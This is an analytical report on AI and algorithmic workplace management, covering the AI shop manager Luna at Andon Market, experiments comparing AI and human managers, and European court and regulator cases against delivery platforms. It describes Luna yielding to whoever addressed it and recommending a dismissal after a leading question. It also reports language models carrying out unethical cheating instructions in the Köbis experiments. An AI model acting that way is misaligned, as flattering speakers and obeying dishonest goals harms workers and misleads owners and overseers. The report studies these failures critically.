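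Luna had written the relevant rules months earlier, after Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to shorter hours or termination. Luna then stopped applying this attendance policy. Andon Labs says the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, but Luna found it when asked to search. The text had evidently survived, but Luna had not looked for it when a worker was late.

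| What people told or asked Luna | What Luna did |
|---|---|
| Andon Labs asked whether the shop had basic rules for employees | Wrote a full handbook |
| The worker said they would arrive at 10.45 | Replied that this was "no problem at all" |
| Andon Labs asked it to find the handbook in its memory | Recommended a documented verbal warning |
| Andon Labs said that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place, and questioned whether the worker was a good fit | Recommended parting ways |

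The worker who promised to arrive at 10.45 clocked in at 11.08. In its reply to the original message, Luna had also said that ten to eleven was always quiet, so the shop was not missing much. Luna may well have been right about that hour, but a manager who judges each late arrival separately can find each one harmless and still lose a good deal of trade over 17 shifts.

After finding the handbook, Luna recommended a verbal warning because there was "no prior formal step on file", but said it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting". A member of Andon Labs' staff then told it about the earlier conversations, wrote that something seemed to go wrong on every one of the worker's shifts, and added, "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Luna recommended dismissal only after that. Petersson, the company's chief executive, admitted to TIME that the remark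 about fit was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, so a human had to deliver it. Laws such as California's rule that a human must confirm automated dismissals are designed for cases in which software proposes a decision and a person checks it. At Andon Market, a staff member at Andon Labs suggested the outcome, Luna agreed, and Andon Labs then approved it. The review could still have caught an error in Luna's reasoning, but it was not an independent check on the staff member's view of the worker.

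In the extracts, the worker also messaged that they were heading out to another store, and Luna replied "STOP, please do not leave", because nobody else was there. When the front-door camera showed an empty shop with its door open, Luna recorded that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit". The dismissal had therefore been decided before the worker walked out, so the incident cannot have been a reason for it, although several reports present it as part of the case. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) also describes a snack run that the worker made on the company card after Luna had first approved and then forbidden it.

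Luna then quickly recommended a candidate to fill the vacancy who had missed their first interview and may have lacked the right qualifications, even though it had just lost an employee over attendance.

### What remains unclear about the dismissal

Reports disagree about which model made the recommendation. Andon Labs' announcement and Mint say Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, while The Next Web says Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier reports say Luna started on a Claude Sonnet model, so the company probably upgraded it and The Next Web gave the older version. The OECD's April entry mentions Google models as well. Learning from the case requires knowing which model wrote which message, because the one that excused the first late arrivals may not be the one that recommended dismissal.

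Accounts differ on the more important question of whether the worker received any warnings. The Next Web says that Luna issued "progressive warnings" and arranged extra training for months, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, also reports repeated warnings. But in the log extracts, Luna found no formal step on file. According to TechFeed, a Japanese summary of The Decoder's reporting, Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

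These accounts are consistent if people at Andon Labs spoke to the worker and Luna had no record of it. But the reports describe those talks differently. The Indian Express refers to several offline conversations, Mint calls them formal, and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says that the staff member told Luna about earlier warnings. Under Luna's handbook, lateness could lead to termination only after a warning, so an informal talk about punctuality would not have been enough. Luna seems to have accepted the staff member's statement without asking for dates or notes.

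The policy also counted only unexcused late arrivals. A worker who gives notice and hears that it is "no problem at all" could reasonably believe the lateness was excused. Luna's leniency may therefore have harmed the worker. They were on time for only six of the 23 shifts, so their third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If Luna had excused none of those three and they fell within 30 days, a warning then would have left the worker at least 14 shifts to improve.

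The worker did not reply to TIME, which withheld their name by agreement with Andon Labs, so it is unclear whether they had a reason for being late, such as transport or illness, or a chance to challenge the recommendation before the company acted on it. Anthropic did not comment before publication.

Petersson argues that a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner, so the company saw nothing unethical in the decision. Carson agreed that a human would probably have acted earlier. They may be right about the outcome, given that the worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. But a fair procedure also requires that the worker know which rule applies and when they have broken it, and Luna's messages made both harder to know.

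Andon Labs also says in its announcement, quoted by The Indian Express, that "most models would have done the same". Even if that is right, it may mean only that other models would respond the same way to the staff member's account and the same leading question. It would not show that the account was accurate, or that any of those models would have raised the matter unprompted.

### Whose interests Luna served

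Luna's principal was the owner, who had asked for a profit, but for months it treated staff in ways that favoured them at the owner's expense. Each morning the shop stayed closed tended to lower the bank balance, which the owner wanted Luna to raise, so this was not a measurement failure like the one in the call-centre example.

The record fits a simpler pattern, in which Luna tended to give whoever was writing to it what they seemed to want. It was understanding with the late worker and with people who asked for time off at short notice, and it recommended a dismissal when the staff member at Andon Labs wanted one. Claudius had behaved similarly when customers asked for discounts. LobsterBlog attributes the agents' kindness to their training, which is plausible, since developers train these models to help the people they talk to.

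Two pieces of evidence count against this reading. First, Luna refused when the worker tried to leave the shop empty, and it withdrew its approval for the snack run. Second, when it changed its recommendation from a warning to dismissal, it had also received new information. If formal conversations had already failed, its own policy gave it a reason to go beyond a warning, whatever the staff member wanted.

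The new information and the leading question arrived together, so it is impossible to tell from the logs which one changed the recommendation. Andon Labs could find out by giving the model the same attendance record with the claim about earlier conversations, the leading question, both, or neither. If the question alone turned a warning into a dismissal, the agent would be following the speaker's suggestion. A further version could end with the worker apologizing or explaining, to test whether the recommendation changed back.

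An agent that follows whoever spoke last endangers workers in a different way from one that relentlessly pursues profit. It may be pleasant to work for until someone senior wants something done about a particular employee, and then it can supply a reasoned case for what that person already wanted. It can also harm the owner, because any employee or customer who writes to it often enough can obtain concessions that the owner would refuse.

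Petersson expects future models to err toward harshness. They are "increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and to follow goals", he told TIME, and he doubts that people would want to live with such models if the models could fire staff. Claude Opus 4.6's conduct in Vending-Bench gives his worry some support. But Luna, which apparently ran on a later model from the same family and was instructed to make a profit, still needed prompting to issue even a warning. This contrast suggests that harshness depends on the instruction and the setting as well as the model.

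### What one shop can show

Andon Market shows that an agent can already do much of a shop manager's job, including advertising vacancies, interviewing, setting pay and recommending a dismissal. It also shows failures that a designer might not have anticipated, such as the agent writing a rule and then never consulting it. A single shop cannot show how often such failures would occur elsewhere. There was also no similar shop with a human manager, so the case cannot show whether an AI manager is kinder or harsher than a human one.

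The experimenters also influenced the result they reported. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' admission that "we had to remind her to act". Without those reminders, Luna might have acted a month later or tolerated the lateness until the money ran out. An ordinary owner, who has no reason to wait to see what an agent does, would probably have stepped in sooner. The company could also afford to guarantee wages while the shop lost money, which few shopkeepers can.

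Andon Labs has an interest in how people see this work. Petersson has said that the company's vision is "to automate everything", and in September it announced that it was opening up its platform. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose. The company's stated purpose is to measure what agents can do before others rely on them, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists deception, power-seeking and scamming customers among the behaviours the company looks for. Marketing and measurement are compatible purposes, and it is hard to say which way they would bias the company's reports, since a startling failure attracts as much attention as a success.

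The company disclosed facts that weaken its headline, including the leading question and Luna's original recommendation. Outsiders have also confirmed some of its account. A colleague of the dismissed worker told Pirate Wires that the worker had been unreliable, the two visitors from Boston also had trouble with Luna, and a reporter from SFGate found no customers in September. The OECD's database entry on the dismissal, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), is less helpful because its title presents the financial losses as a result of the dismissal, although the shop had been losing money since April.

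These outside checks cover how well the shop is run more than how it treats the worker. The evidence about the worker's treatment is mostly messages that the employer selected. Andon Labs could let an outside researcher read the complete log, including the notes Luna consulted at each step and every instruction from the Board. The researcher could then compare the log with the clock-in records and any notes of the offline conversations. The researcher would also need to hear from the worker, who may know of conversations that Luna never recorded.

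## AI and human managers compared in theory and experiments

Economists have modelled when a firm would prefer an AI manager to a human one, and several experiments have compared the two directly. Luna's record at Andon Market offers no such comparison. Most of the experiments measure how people respond to being managed. The experiments on dishonesty also examine what a machine does when the person instructing it would gain from cheating.

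### When a firm would prefer an AI manager

*AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, an unpublished paper by three economists at the University of Hong Kong (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026), models a firm that pays a worker a fixed wage and delegates supervision to either a human or an AI. The effort the job requires is harder for the worker on some days than on others, and only the worker observes how hard it is. A human manager can adjust supervision to context as it arises, such as signs that a worker is exhausted. The AI manager can respond only to public information, but it has an advantage in commitment because it can be relied on to enforce the rules.

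Li and colleagues use a model of relational contracting, in which people keep promises that no court could enforce because they want the relationship to continue. One such promise is to go easy on a worker on bad days in return for honest effort on the others. They find that if the firm can set any positive wage, human management becomes more attractive as the future value of the relationship rises. By the same logic, a firm that expects to lose most of its staff within months would lean towards AI management.

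In the model, a higher minimum wage makes firms more likely to adopt AI managers and can leave workers worse off because supervision becomes stricter. To illustrate with simplified, invented numbers, suppose a day's work is worth 10 to the firm and costs the worker 4 in effort on an ordinary day but 14 on a bad one, and one day in five is bad. A human manager recognises and excuses the bad day, so the worker works four days at a total cost of 16. The AI manager requires all five days, which raises the cost to 30. The worker accepts any wage that covers the cost.

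| Minimum pay for five days | Firm's profit with human manager | Firm's profit with AI manager | Firm chooses | Worker's pay minus effort cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 20 | Human | 0 |
| 19 | 21 | 20 | Human | 3 |
| 22 | 18 | 20 | AI | 0 |
| 36 | 4 | 14 | AI | 6 |

The human manager's leniency saves the firm money only because the worker accepts lower pay in return. With no minimum, the firm saves 14 in pay and gives up 10 in output. A minimum of 22 cuts the saving to 8, which no longer covers the lost output, so the firm switches to the AI. Compared with the lower minimum, the worker's pay rises from 19 to 30, but the worker also works an extra day, a burden equivalent to 14 in pay, and ends up 3 worse off. A minimum of 36 leaves the worker better off than in any other row, so raising the minimum does not always harm the worker. The AI manager serves the firm well throughout,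 and the worker's loss at 22 reflects a conflict of interest between the worker and the firm.

Li and colleagues also find that more able workers are more likely to have an AI manager when there is no binding minimum wage, but a human manager when there is one. The example can explain the first result, since the firm loses more output by excusing a highly productive worker. It can't explain the reversal because it leaves out the continuing relationship between firm and worker.

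These results depend on the assumption that an AI manager is less flexible but more consistent than a human. That assumption fits a fixed rule, such as an automatic warning after an hour of idle time, better than it fits a language-model agent. Luna made allowances for the late worker's messages and forgot its own attendance policy, so it was neither inflexible nor consistent. An AI manager's commitment to its rules also depends on the owner. If the owner lets supervisors cancel any penalty the software imposes, workers have less reason to expect it to enforce the rules.

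### Whether workers try harder

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reports an online experiment that paired 244 workers with 244 "principals", nearly all of them students in Vienna. In each round, the workers had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to their exact midpoints. The worker and the principal each earned about six cents for every slider the worker placed correctly.

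Before each of five rounds, either the principal or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum number of sliders, which was 4, 13 or 26 depending on the group. A worker who missed the minimum earned nothing. The algorithm imposed it at random half the time, but the researchers told participants only that an algorithm would decide.

Over the five rounds, workers placed 2.4 more sliders when a human principal imposed a minimum than when the principal chose not to. The average was about 28 sliders. When the algorithm made the decision, imposing a minimum had no detectable effect. How high the minimum was made no detectable difference, whether the human or the algorithm set it.

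Three limitations weaken this evidence for human managers. The difference between the two effects was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the preregistered analysis, which covered only the first round, found no effect of either kind of control. Human principals also chose when to impose a minimum, so the workers they controlled may have differed from those they left alone.

By the same estimates, workers with a minimum performed almost equally well whoever had imposed it. Workers whose human principal set no minimum placed about two fewer sliders than everyone else. Some of that gap may have existed from the start, because the workers assigned to human principals had placed 1.7 fewer sliders on average in a practice round. Human control may therefore have increased effort by less than the headline result suggests.

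Afterwards, each worker could send the principal up to 100 points, which the researchers tripled, and the principal could return some or none. Workers whom a human had controlled were less likely to send anything. This measures trust in the principal and is only weak evidence of trust in the algorithm. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three recent meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), which found that automated monitoring increases stress but does not consistently improve performance.

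A much smaller trial tested an AI manager that coached people instead of setting thresholds. The American company Inspira ran it with academics from three universities at Student Marketing Agency, a Vancouver firm whose student employees work remotely with flexible hours. The software helped staff plan their schedules, sent reminders and checked their timekeeping. The study divided 27 people from the firm into three groups, according to the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*

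| Who coached the group | Success in getting staff to plan their day in advance | Success in getting staff to log in on time |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 45% | 44% |
| AI manager | 44% | 42% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

If the groups were equal in size, each had about nine members, so a few unusually organised people could account for much of the 72 per cent. The third group also had two managers encouraging it to plan, and a second human manager might have helped as much as the AI did. Punctuality barely differed between the groups.

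Grensing-Pophal's *Is There Management Potential for AI?*, which apparently describes the same trial, reports that the AI got people to plan their days 74 per cent of the time and the human manager 60 per cent. The AI clearly beat the human manager in this account, but they tied in the BBC's. This discrepancy matters because Inspira sells the software and helped to run the trial. Neither account reports whether the staff's work improved, and planning and punctuality are only proxies for that.

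### Whether workers accept AI managers

People tend to dislike the idea of an AI manager. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the United Kingdom and found that 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, while 35 per cent disapproved of AI assistants and 30 per cent of AI co-workers. Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job* reports a later poll of 600 British employees, commissioned by the company Careerminds UK, in which 74 per cent preferred feedback from their line manager and 14 per cent preferred it from an AI. But 37 per cent expected an AI manager to make them more productive, and 26 per cent expected it to make them less productive.

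Dong and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers spent about 15 minutes on a 100-question personality test. One group expected a researcher to judge whether they had taken it seriously, and the other expected an algorithm to do so. Both groups knew that a $1.30 bonus depended on the verdict. The algorithm was a short script that applied the same criteria as the researcher, so the groups differed mainly in who they believed was judging them.

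The type of manager made no significant difference. In both groups, 64 per cent of workers took the test seriously, and the groups reported similar motivation. The next day, 363 workers returned for their verdicts, half of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Workers who had taken the test seriously but lost the bonus considered this unfair, but no more so when the algorithm had judged them than when a human had. The type of manager also did not affect their willingness to do a similar task again.

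The survey and the experiment may disagree because people predict their own reactions badly and mind an AI manager less once they have one. But the two studies also had different participants and questions, which could explain the gap instead. A worker might let an algorithm decide a $1.30 bonus and still object to one that can fire them. Survey respondents were more likely to disapprove of an AI manager if they thought it would reduce their autonomy or leave them no way to appeal, while their views of its competence mattered much less. The experiment was a two-day task for an anonymous client, which gave people little reason to worry about autonomy or appeals.

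In other experiments, the type of manager did matter. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, describes five studies in which people felt they had lower status under an algorithmic manager, apparently because having one implied that their work was simple. Some participants received live instructions and feedback from a manager based on GPT-3, an early language model. The review also describes an "empathy penalty", in which people rate the same supportive message as less empathetic if they believe an AI wrote it.

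### Lower pay without complaint

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that gave workers a harder task and gave the software more influence over their pay. In it, 382 players of the video game Minecraft worked in a simulated factory inside the game. They had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which requires gathering materials and making other tools first. Before starting, they rated themselves as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, a manager rated them on the same scale and paid them nothing for beginner, 20 cents for intermediate or 50 cents for advanced.

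The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a highly skilled human player, and the second was a human who saw an AI's recommendation. The third was a "rules" AI, which used human-defined principles to judge how quickly workers progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe. The fourth was a "trees" AI, a decision-tree model that reaches a rating through a series of yes-or-no tests. The researchers trained it on crowdworkers' assessments of recorded play.

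| Manager | Rated beginner | Rated intermediate | Rated advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human advised by AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rules AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| Trees AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |

The rules AI paid workers about 40 per cent less than human managers did, yet the researchers detected no fall in workers' motivation or sense of fairness. Under a human manager, workers rated below their own assessment felt much less fairly treated than those rated above it. This difference was smaller under the rules AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see an algorithm's rating as impersonal and so are less likely to take a low one as disrespect. When a human delivered ratings shaped by the same AI's advice, workers' sense of fairness again depended on how the rating compared with their own.

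The trees AI paid about 60 per cent less than human managers, and workers' fairness ratings and motivation fell under it. Workers therefore won't accept just any rating from a machine, but the experiment can't show whether they objected to the size of the pay cut or to how this system judged them.

The ratings suggest another reason for the calm under the rules AI. It gave the lowest rating, which meant no pay, to 11 per cent of workers, compared with 23 per cent under human managers. It was not detectably more likely than human managers to rate workers below their own assessments, but it was much less likely to rate them above. Most of the pay cut came from its giving fewer "advanced" ratings. Workers who considered themselves intermediate, but whom a human would have rated advanced, got the 20 cents they expected and had no way to know that they would have earned 30 cents more under a human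 manager.

Dong and colleagues point out that the experiment lasted about 40 minutes and that workers could not talk to one another. In a real job, people eventually compare their pay, as Amazon's warehouse workers compare their rates in online forums. The participants were also mostly young men who play Minecraft. The experiment may have missed a fall in motivation, particularly with fewer than 100 workers under each manager.

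The rules AI rated almost no one as advanced, though nobody had told it to save money. For an owner who wanted accurate ratings, this would be a measurement failure, and good players might eventually leave. The same ratings would help an owner who wanted cheap labour, at the workers' expense. The workers' answers about fairness would be the same in both cases.

Workers' acceptance of an AI manager is therefore poor evidence that it deserves trust, because they judge it by what they can see. The serious workers on Mechanical Turk recognised a wrong verdict because they knew how carefully they had answered. The Minecraft players knew their own skill but not what a human manager would have paid them, much as Uber's drivers see their own pay but not the passenger's fare. An employer could improve fairness ratings by hiding such comparisons, without treating anyone better. Testing whether an AI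 manager deserves trust requires comparing its decisions with a standard that doesn't depend on workers' reactions, such as actual skill or the terms of a contract.

### Delegation and dishonesty

A trustworthy manager would also have to refuse some of what its owner wants. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. Several used a die-roll task, in which people can earn more by reporting a higher number than the die showed.

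People cheated far more when they could get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, compared with only 12 to 16 per cent when they delegated the task by setting the machine a broad goal, according to Disabled World. An earlier version of the paper, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that requests for cheating also rose when people instructed the machine by training it on examples. These effects appeared whether people chose to delegate or had to, which suggests that they were caused by how people gave instructions, and not simply by dishonest people being keener to delegate.

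Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model. People did not always request more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Adding explicit prohibitions written for the particular task could reduce this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

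All four models are older than the one that apparently ran Andon Market at the time of the dismissal, and newer models may comply either more or less often. Misreporting a die roll also has no obvious victim. A model might refuse more often to cheat a named worker out of wages, or it might fail to identify the harm if the worker appeared only as a row in a payroll file.

The results still matter for any owner who gives an AI manager a goal without saying how to reach it. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to cut the wage bill by 10 per cent. The agent could lawfully schedule fewer hours when the shop is quiet, but it could also round down the time staff recorded or reject valid overtime claims. The owner gains either way, without having asked for, or perhaps even considered, anything improper.

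An owner who wanted a human manager to underpay staff would usually have to hint at it, and the manager might refuse, warn the staff or later give evidence. An owner who gives software a goal doesn't need to hint, and an obedient model is much less likely to refuse. An AI manager given only a goal is not always harsh, as Luna's leniency shows. But an inspector who read the instruction to cut wages by 10 per cent would find nothing wrong with it, and could discover the underpayment only by comparing the hours people worked with the hours the agent paid for.

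## Italian and Dutch cases against delivery and ride-hailing platforms

Checking whether an AI manager acted as it should requires records, which the employer usually holds. Courts and regulators in Italy and the Netherlands have forced delivery and ride-hailing platforms to produce some of those records, and have ruled against platforms that would not explain themselves. Unions in Bologna used discrimination law to challenge a ranking without knowing its formula. Most of the other cases were based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

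### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

Until November 2020, the food-delivery company Deliveroo ranked its Italian riders to decide when they could book work. Every Monday it opened the next week's calendar in three stages. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics could book from 11.00, the next 25 per cent from 15.00 and everyone else from 17.00, according to the Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the court order that decided the case. Riders in the later groups could choose only from the remaining sessions.

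A rider's group depended on two indices, reliability and participation. The reliability index fell when a rider booked a session but did not log in within its first 15 minutes. The participation index reflected how often the rider was available between 20.00 and 22.00 from Friday to Sunday, the most important hours for food delivery. The app checked riders' locations and let them log in only from inside the delivery zone they had booked.

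One rider testified that he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. He had dropped from the second group to the third when late cancellations cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent. By his account, he lost at least 11 hours of work a week as a result. Recovery would also have been slow, because the statistics covered a rider's last 14 working days. Someone who worked one day a week would need 14 weeks to replace the whole record.

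Three local unions sued in December 2019, arguing that the ranking penalised strikes. Deliveroo replied that a rider who was ill or on strike could log in and then decline every order. The judge, Chiara Zompì, rejected this because the rider would still have to travel to the delivery zone, which amounts to turning up for work. Strikers could not be expected to cancel early either, since that would give Deliveroo time to replace them.

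The judge found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Deliveroo treated all missed sessions alike, whether the rider had a trivial reason, was on strike, was ill or was caring for a sick child. Because the law protects some of these absences, ignoring the reasons penalised riders for using their rights. Deliveroo said it had no need to know the reasons because riders were self-employed, but its own witness admitted that staff already corrected riders' statistics after technical failures and certain accidents. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could make exceptions and had chosen not to make them for strikes or illness.

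The ranking helped Deliveroo fill its busiest hours. Penalizing riders for striking probably helped the company too, so this part of the dispute looks like a conflict of interest. The treatment of illness may have been partly a measurement failure, since a company gains little by demoting a dependable rider who had flu.

### What Deliveroo did not explain

Deliveroo denied that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower a rider's statistics, but it told riders on its website that this could happen. The company's witness first denied any effect on reliability, then accepted that a late cancellation might affect participation.

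In Italian discrimination cases, claimants must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. Deliveroo never told the court exactly how it calculated its riders' statistics, so the judge relied on the website and the witnesses and decided the point against the company. She did not treat Deliveroo's silence as proof of everything the unions alleged. Without the formula, the court could not determine how much each absence affected a rider or how many riders had lost work.

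Deliveroo had withdrawn the ranking by the hearing and argued there was nothing left to decide. The judge disagreed, because the unions also wanted damages and a declaration of discrimination. On 31 December 2020 she ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and pay the unions €50,000.

The Bologna ruling covers only Deliveroo's booking system. Commentators often describe it as a ruling against "Frank", Deliveroo's name for one of its algorithms, as Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020) and Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo’s Algorithm* do. Deliveroo told the court that Frank was separate software for assigning orders.

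### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Data access requests, such as those behind the Oxford study of Uber drivers' pay, are based on this right. If the organisation makes automated decisions about a person, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences.

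Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) describes this right as a prohibition. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

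The duty to explain the logic applies "at least" to decisions covered by Article 22. A company that can show a person took the decision may therefore avoid both the prohibition and much of the duty to explain. This gives platforms a strong reason to argue that their staff are involved, so much of the litigation concerns what those staff actually did.

Workers do not have to bring these cases alone. National data protection authorities can inspect premises, demand documents, order changes and impose fines.

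### How inspectors examined Foodinho

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined two delivery companies: Foodinho, which runs the Glovo service in Italy, €2.6 million, and Deliveroo €2.5 million. According to Zona-M's *Foodinho and Glovo get a slap on the wrist* (2021), Foodinho had not adequately explained how its algorithm evaluated riders or given them a way to challenge its decisions. IAPP's *Garante serves up 2.5M euro fine over gig worker privacy* reports that in Deliveroo's case the Garante objected to the opaque algorithms that managed about 8,000 workers and to excessive location tracking.

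A second investigation of Foodinho began after the rider Sebastian Galassi died following a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. Soon afterwards, his account received a message saying that Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken the terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error, but according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), an employee had closed the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and the software then sent its standard message for every change of status.

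The error therefore lay in how someone had configured the software. It affected other riders too, and an apology to Galassi's family would not have corrected it. The message implied that deactivation was final, even though riders could sometimes recover their accounts by replying or supplying a document.

Inspectors visited Foodinho several times between December 2022 and July 2023. They watched staff use the platform, looked at its databases and asked the company to explain what they found. In 2022, Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 Italian accounts and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 couriers had completed a delivery since January 2022, so either Foodinho blocked some riders more than once or the total includes accounts that nobody was using.

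Foodinho could block a rider's account because a document had expired or because the rider was holding too much of customers' cash. The first notice was automatic, but staff checked the documents that riders sent to lift the block. When Foodinho suspected fraud, it suspended the account and emailed the rider, who had six days to reply. A rider who missed the email could lose the account before giving their side.

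### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho also had an "excellence score" that affected when riders could book slots. It covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the platform, and recent days counted more. The weights varied by city, and the Garante published those for Florence.

| Part of the score | What it measured | Weight in Florence |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Orders delivered | 45% |
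| Customer rating | Feedback from customers | 33% |
| High-demand slots | Work during the six busiest hours of the week | 17% |
| No-show | Booked slots for which the rider did not check in | 5% |

The software rescaled each part of a rider's score, and then the total, against other riders in the same city. If the lowest rider had 4 and the highest had 5, it stretched the scores to run from 0 to 5. A rider with 4.2 would get 1.0, because 4.2 is one-fifth of the way from 4 to 5. Small differences could therefore become large ones, and a rider's score could fall because colleagues improved, much as in Amazon's ranking of warehouse workers. Foodinho later told the Garante that it intended to stop rescaling.

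Foodinho denied that the scoring was fully automated, partly because staff could add places to a time slot. Adding places lets more riders work but does not involve reviewing anyone's score. The provisions cited in the Garante's decision include Article 22(3), which requires human intervention and a chance to contest a decision (Enforcement Tracker, 2024).

Inspection could also clear up suspicions. In July 2023, Foodinho's representatives could not at first explain a "rating" that the app received alongside the excellence score. They later said it was left over from an old version of the app. The inspectors confirmed that its value was 4.5, which the company said was the default for every courier. A courier who saw only their own 4.5 could easily have mistaken it for a judgement of their work.

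### Data sharing and the 2024 orders

The inspectors confirmed that the app sent riders' email addresses and phone numbers to Braze, which sends messages for Glovo. Google Maps, built into the app, also collected riders' locations outside their booked slots. Foodinho said it received this information but did not use it.

In *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, activists say the investigation confirmed what they had found by analysing the app's network traffic. This method reveals where an app sends data, even if the company doesn't mention it in a privacy notice. It can't show how software on the company's servers ranks riders, so the inspectors needed access to the system to learn that. The activists also say regulators elsewhere could reuse the findings, because Glovo supplies the app to its subsidiaries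 in other countries.

In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024). The fine amounts to at most about €143 per courier. The Garante also ordered the company to stop using facial recognition and sharing couriers' locations with third parties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations*.

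Foodinho had itself suspended facial recognition in 2022 after software faults caused failed checks that could have led to unjustified blocks, but it later brought the system back. After the 2024 decision, it asked for more time, and the Garante extended the deadline for deleting biometric data from 30 days to 120, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports.

### Missing records in Milan

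Foodinho told inspectors in 2023 that it kept location data for up to ten years, partly in case of employment disputes. In January 2026 it told a Milan court that it had deleted riders' shift data. LaPresse's *Glovo in tribunale* (2026) reports that the court had ordered the company to produce this data, and that four riders were seeking employee rights and back pay for 2019 to 2025.

The company's general manager testified that the privacy officer had told the company to delete everything. The company's lawyer said the deletion began on 19 May 2025, after the scoring system was abolished. The riders' lawyer found this implausible because the company had supplied the same kind of data in another case filed that year. The general manager, who had taken over in September 2025, said he did not know how the old scoring had worked.

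The GDPR requires companies to delete data they no longer need, but it lets them keep data for legal claims. If deletion left workers unable to prove their case, companies could benefit from destroying evidence. Courts can reduce that incentive by placing the burden of proof on the company, as the Bologna judge did over late cancellations.

Agenda Digitale's *Amazon, così la tecnologia viola la dignità dei lavoratori* reports that in February 2026 the Garante banned an Amazon company from using information about more than 1,800 workers at a warehouse in Passo Corese. Managers had interviewed staff after absences and recorded illnesses, strikes and relatives' health problems. France's earlier fine on Amazon concerned the timing of work rather than notes on workers' private lives.

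The software recommended these interviews partly based on the Bradford factor, which multiplies the square of the number of absences by the total days missed. Ten separate days off score 1,000, while one ten-day absence scores 10. A worker with a recurring illness can therefore score far higher than one who missed the same number of days in a single absence.

Deliveroo broke the law by ignoring why workers were absent, while the Garante objected to Amazon recording the reasons. A company can comply with both decisions if someone outside the worker's management checks the evidence for a protected absence and excludes that absence from the score, so that managers never need to see a diagnosis.

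### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, sued in Amsterdam, where both companies had entities that handled driver data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three rulings on 4 April 2023. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary says these drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with Uber, and lost significant income.

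Uber said that specialist staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown this review to be more than symbolic. It had not established that the reviewers were qualified, and they had not heard from the drivers before deciding. A reviewer who sees only the pattern that triggered a fraud alert has little reason to disagree with the software. The driver might explain the pattern, for example by showing that a road closure had forced a detour. In *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati treats the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement requires.

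In a second case, British drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated average ratings, according to WageIndicator. The court treated trip allocation and pricing as automated decisions with significant effects because they influence what drivers earn. This extended the law beyond dismissals. One badly matched trip may cost a driver very little, but the losses can add up because the software makes such decisions all day.

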